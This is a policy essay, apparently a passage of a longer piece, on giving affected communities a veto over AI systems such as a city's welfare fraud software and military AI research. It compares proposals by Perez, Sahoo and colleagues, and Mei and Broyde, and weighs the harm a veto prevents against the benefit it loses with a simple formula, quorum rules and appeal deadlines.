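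Developers and deployers often have such a reason. Perez notes that the company that knows most about a model usually has a strong financial and legal interest in keeping it running. It also designs the tests and interprets the results. A panel of claimants would lean the other way, since its members would see little of the savings. Letting the panel decide is an improvement if wrongly launching the software does more damage than wrongly holding it back.

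A veto is often justified when the harm is irreversible, because even generous court-ordered compensation is then inadequate. Stopping the system after the harm is done is inadequate too. Perez points out that switching off an AI agent doesn't recall the messages it has sent or reverse the trades it has completed.

A delay can limit irreversible harm without giving anyone a veto. Perez suggests a waiting period before certain actions become final, so that a bank holds a transfer before settling it, or a deleted file stays recoverable. The welfare department could similarly keep paying flagged claimants while investigators check them. It would lose some money to fraudsters, but a false flag would do much less damage, so the case for a veto would be weaker.

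### Hold-ups and too many vetoes

People with a veto may use it to extract payment. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a park, or $10 million in total. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total, so everyone could gain from a sale. But the owners can guess that the town would pay more than that, and if enough of them hold out for more than $10,000 each, the town gets no park. If every claimant had a personal veto over the fraud software, one of them could likewise demand $5,000 to approve it.

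Denying people a veto creates the opposite problem. If a factory may pollute freely, 10,000 neighbours could in theory pay it to stop, but each has an incentive to let the others pay, so the pollution can continue even if it costs the neighbours more than it earns the factory. A single panel that decides by majority vote avoids both problems fairly well, because the department has one body to deal with and no individual claimant can hold out.

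The panel could still bargain for claimants as a group, and to some extent it should. IHRB warns that the enforceable community agreements it recommends depend on a community's bargaining power, which a veto supplies. But it would be worrying if the panel accepted a new community centre in return for allowing software that wrongly flagged the people it represented. Limiting the panel to stated objections about the software would make such a trade harder.

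The number of vetoes also matters. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Heller (1998) explained why many Moscow shops stood empty while kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods. He called the problem an *anticommons*, in which several owners can each keep others out of a scarce resource and nobody can use it effectively. This is the reverse of overfishing, where too many people may use the resource. *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons* re-examines the Russian evidence, so Moscow is safer as an illustration than as proof. The logic still applies to an AI system that needs separate consent from a regulator, a city council, a works council and a claimants' panel.

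Legislators can reduce this risk by giving several groups seats on one body instead of giving each group a veto. This is easier to do at the start, because reuniting scattered rights can be "brutal and slow", as Heller puts it.

### Unrepresentative holders and absent beneficiaries

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a government could take over a veto body and use it against its critics. They reply that the alternative is no governance at all and certain militarisation of AI research. This overstates the case, since export controls and courts already block some uses. Their suggested safeguards, which include a narrow scope, published decisions, appeals and international observers, are more persuasive.

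Even a carefully drafted veto rule can leave room for abuse. One sample rule would allow a veto if research applies directly to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control "and" a defence agency funded it, "or" defence organisations had approached the researcher about using it, "or" the publication explicitly discusses weapons. It is unclear whether the research must always apply directly to such weapons, or whether meeting one of the last two conditions is enough. If it is enough, a paper warning about these weapons would qualify because it discusses them, and a committee that wanted to silence its author could choose that reading.

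A community's leaders may also treat some of its members badly. Mei and Broyde cite *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) to show how far tribal self-government extends. The tribe denied membership to the children of women who married outsiders but accepted the children of men who did, and the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not override the rule on equal-protection grounds. The case also shows that a community's power to block outside interference may do little for the people its own rules exclude.

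Elections and fixed terms would help, as would letting individuals keep their right to sue. A panel that holds only a veto can also do only limited damage, because it can block useful software but can't order the department to run anything. If the department captured the panel, claimants would be in roughly the same position as without one, except that the city could say they had agreed.

A veto can harm people who have no say in whether it is used. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a factory that burns cheap coal near a wealthy neighbourhood, employs low-paid workers and sells mostly to poor customers. If the homeowners can shut it down, they get cleaner air at the expense of much poorer people. Making the homeowners compensate the factory for switching to better coal would protect both the air and the jobs. Similarly, a hospital's patients might veto an AI diagnostic system that would mostly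 help people who aren't ill yet.

Future patients can't attend the meeting, but the hospital can speak for them and has the staff and money to do so. An organisation that wants to use a system will generally argue for its benefits, while the people the system may harm are often scattered and poorly funded. That makes the objection less serious, though a panel should still have to hear from people who would benefit and explain a refusal to them.

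### Rival countries and elected governments

A country that lets local groups block AI may fall behind one that doesn't. This is a weak objection to a veto over welfare software, since no country will lose a technological race because one city spent longer testing its fraud scores. It is a much stronger objection to vetoes over military systems and the most advanced models.

However, rival governments also keep powers to stop AI. Perez's survey lists seven instruments with binding stop requirements, and five of them are Chinese, South Korean or Vietnamese. China's regulators can order a generative AI service suspended if its provider refuses to correct a violation, and Vietnam's authorities can suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. But these powers belong to officials, and the Chinese ones are mainly for controlling information, so they don't show that a country would stay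 competitive if it gave the public a veto.

Sahoo and colleagues write about military uses, where the objection is hardest to answer. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that restraint can work across borders. The number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine since the treaty took effect in 1970, while some forecasters expected 20 or 30 by the 1980s. But the treaty relied on international inspections, and North Korea still left it in 2003. A veto committee at an American university would have no authority over a laboratory abroad.

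Some people object that elected governments should make these decisions, because a council answers to every voter and a claimants' panel answers to a few. The council can meet much of this objection by creating the panel itself, under a law that defines the panel's powers and that the council can repeal. The panel would then be using authority the voters' representatives had given it. The council could also keep a right to override a refusal by a public vote, with written reasons. A good reason to share the power is that claimants are a small minority whom the council can easily ignore.

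The objection is a bigger problem for Mei and Broyde, who derive a community's authority from constitutional principle. They leave open whether a tenants' council could lawfully block a state programme, or whether that would unlawfully transfer public power to a private group. They also don't settle why a tenants' council should qualify when a union, a school board or a church might not. Anyone drafting a law would have to answer both questions.

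### Weighing harm prevented against benefit lost

Even an honest and representative panel will make mistakes. It may stop a harmless system or let a harmful one through. Whether its veto is worth having depends on how often it makes each mistake and how much each one costs. The veto does more good than harm when

p(1 − m)H > (1 − p)fB

Here *p* is the chance that the system is harmful, *H* is the harm a harmful system would do, minus any good, and *B* is the benefit of a harmless system. The missed-stop rate *m* is the share of harmful systems that the panel lets through, and the false-stop rate *f* is the share of harmless ones that it blocks. On average, the veto prevents the amount of harm on the left side and the amount of benefit on the right.

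The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose *p* is 0.1, *H* is 50, *B* is 10, *f* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.3. With one veto holder, the two sides are

0.1 × 0.7 × 50 = 3.5

0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8

so the veto is worth having. Now suppose ten separate bodies each have a veto and make their mistakes independently. A harmful system gets through only if all ten miss it, and the chance of that is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. The harm prevented rises to about 5.0. But a harmless system survives only if none of the ten blocks it, which has a chance of 0.8^10, or 11 percent. The benefit lost rises to 0.9 × 0.89 × 10, or about 8.0, and the vetoes now do more harm than good.

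Adding a second veto holder prevents another 1.05 of harm but eliminates another 1.44 of benefit. Having four holders would be worse than having no veto at all.

Prompt review changes this result. If a reviewer lifts wrongful stops so quickly that each reduces the benefit by only a tenth of *B*, the benefit lost with ten holders falls from 8.0 to 0.8. This assumes that the reviewer never lifts a justified stop. If the reviewer mistakenly lifted a quarter of the justified stops, the harm prevented would fall to 3.75, still well above the 0.8 of lost benefit.

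Independence, meaning that one body's mistake makes another's no more likely, is a strong assumption. In practice, all ten might read the same misleading test results from the same company. If they always made the same decision, ten vetoes would be exactly as good as one, at 3.5 against 1.8. Real bodies probably fall somewhere between independence and complete agreement. A veto holder who refuses in order to extract money also blocks harmless systems more often than honest error would.

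The formula treats the chance of harm as fixed, so it may understate the value of a veto. In the invented city, the panel's power to refuse led the department to run a new test and fix the software. A department that expects a serious review may also build something safer from the start.

### Rules for a workable veto

With one holder and the other figures unchanged, a veto helps only if the chance of harm is above about 5 percent. At 1 percent, it would prevent 0.35 of harm but destroy 1.98 of benefit, which suggests that requiring consent for every minor office program would be a mistake. If the possible harm were ten times as large, the veto would help at any chance above about 0.6 percent.

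**Stated triggers** can limit the veto to cases where harm is fairly likely or very serious. The city's ordinance might allow a veto if the software flags more than 15 of every 100 honest claimants in any sizeable group. With a precise figure, the department also knows what it has to achieve.

A quorum rule can make wrongful stops rare. The sample charter from Sahoo and colleagues requires five votes out of eight to stop a system. If each member independently made mistakes at the rates above, the committee would stop 81 percent of harmful systems and only 1 percent of harmless ones.

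| Arrangement | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Ten holders, each with a veto | 5.0 | 8.0 | −3.0 |
| Ten holders, with prompt review | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| One committee, five votes of eight | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

The committee's result depends on independence too. Eight members who all trust the same bad data are no better than one.

Temporary stops and fast appeals limit the harm from a mistaken veto. If a system would bring steady benefits for a year, a mistaken stop of about five weeks loses a tenth of them. Sahoo and colleagues' charter gives the committee 30 days to decide, but it sets no deadline for appeals, and the committee revisits its vetoes only once a year. A mistaken veto could therefore last long enough to eliminate the whole year's benefit.

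One solution is to let a stop lapse after a few weeks unless a reviewer confirms it. That is risky if the harm is irreversible, because the system would restart if the reviewer was slow. The system should then stay off until the reviewer decides, and the law should set a short deadline for the decision. Swedish labour inspectors normally visit a halted workplace by the next day, which shows that a quick decision is possible.

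**Penalties for abuse** should apply only to bad faith. Perez notes that passengers who use a train's emergency system without reasonable cause can be fined. But in the example, letting a harmful system through causes a loss of 50, while wrongly blocking a harmless one causes a loss of at most 10, so frightening honest holders out of using their veto would lead to large losses. Sahoo and colleagues would protect people who use a veto in good faith from lawsuits and retaliation.

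People may fail to use a stop right even when nothing threatens them. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. A veto that belongs to everyone may also go unused, so it helps to give named people a duty to consider using it.

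Restart conditions shorten both justified and mistaken stops. Perez wants every emergency order to state what must happen before the system resumes and who may certify that it has. In the invented city, the panel could require a new test showing a rate below 15 in 100 and name the statistician who would check it.

### Three proposals compared

Sahoo and colleagues would let a committee block the transfer or military use of research, but not the research itself or its publication. Any committee member, any faculty member or a community representative from outside the university could start a case, so outsiders would have real standing. Communities would have much less control over the outcome, because they would hold only two of the eight seats on the university committee. A sample rule for research funders could give them a larger share, since it requires at least two community representatives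 on a committee that could have as few as five members. Neither arrangement would bind a company that funded and conducted its own research.

Mei and Broyde would let tribal governments, tenants' councils and similar bodies authorise or reject algorithms within their own areas of authority. The proposal has a fairly solid legal basis for tribes. In *United States v. Mazurie* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the federal prosecution of two non-Indians who kept selling alcohol at their bar, on privately owned land within a reservation, after a tribal council refused them a liquor licence. Mei and Broyde infer that a tribe also has authority over algorithmic systems it runs, even when outsiders use them. Extending this authority to systems that a state or federal agency runs would be harder, and they leave that question open.

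Tenants' councils start from a much weaker position. Federal rules require certain housing providers to give "reasonable consideration" to tenants' concerns, and public housing councils advise on matters such as security and the selection of residents. Mei and Broyde think tenants should "in some cases veto" software that screens applicants or allocates repairs, but that would need a new law. A council alone would also be a poor judge of screening software, because it represents current tenants rather than the applicants the software rejects.

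Perez gives the main power to a public agency. To prevent serious and imminent harm, the agency could order companies that supply computing power or host models to interrupt a particular activity. It would give reasons for the order, which would expire after a short period unless the agency showed a new need for it. The order would also be open to prompt review. These limits deal well with wrongful stops, but affected people would depend on the agency to act.

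Perez does propose two ways for outsiders to intervene. If a deployer, such as a hospital, submitted credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. And where an AI agent controls physical equipment, the equipment would need a manual stop that anyone present could use. Neither would help the welfare claimants, who aren't deployers and have no machine in front of them. The harm to them also builds up over weeks, so it might not count as imminent.

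| Proposal | Who can stop a system | What it covers | Main limits on a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues | A committee with some community members | Transfer and military or abusive use of research | Stated triggers, five of eight votes, appeal, yearly review |
| Mei and Broyde | Tribal governments and, in some cases, tenants' councils | Algorithms within the body's own area of authority | Largely left open |
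| Perez | A public agency | AI activity that threatens serious, imminent harm | Reasons, short expiry, restart conditions, prompt review |

The city could combine parts of these proposals. Claimants would elect most of an eight-member panel, and any five members could refuse consent or pause the software on a stated ground. A tribunal would have ten days to confirm or lift the stop, and the software would stay off in the meantime. The ordinance should also let the panel refuse consent whenever the department fails to provide the test results.
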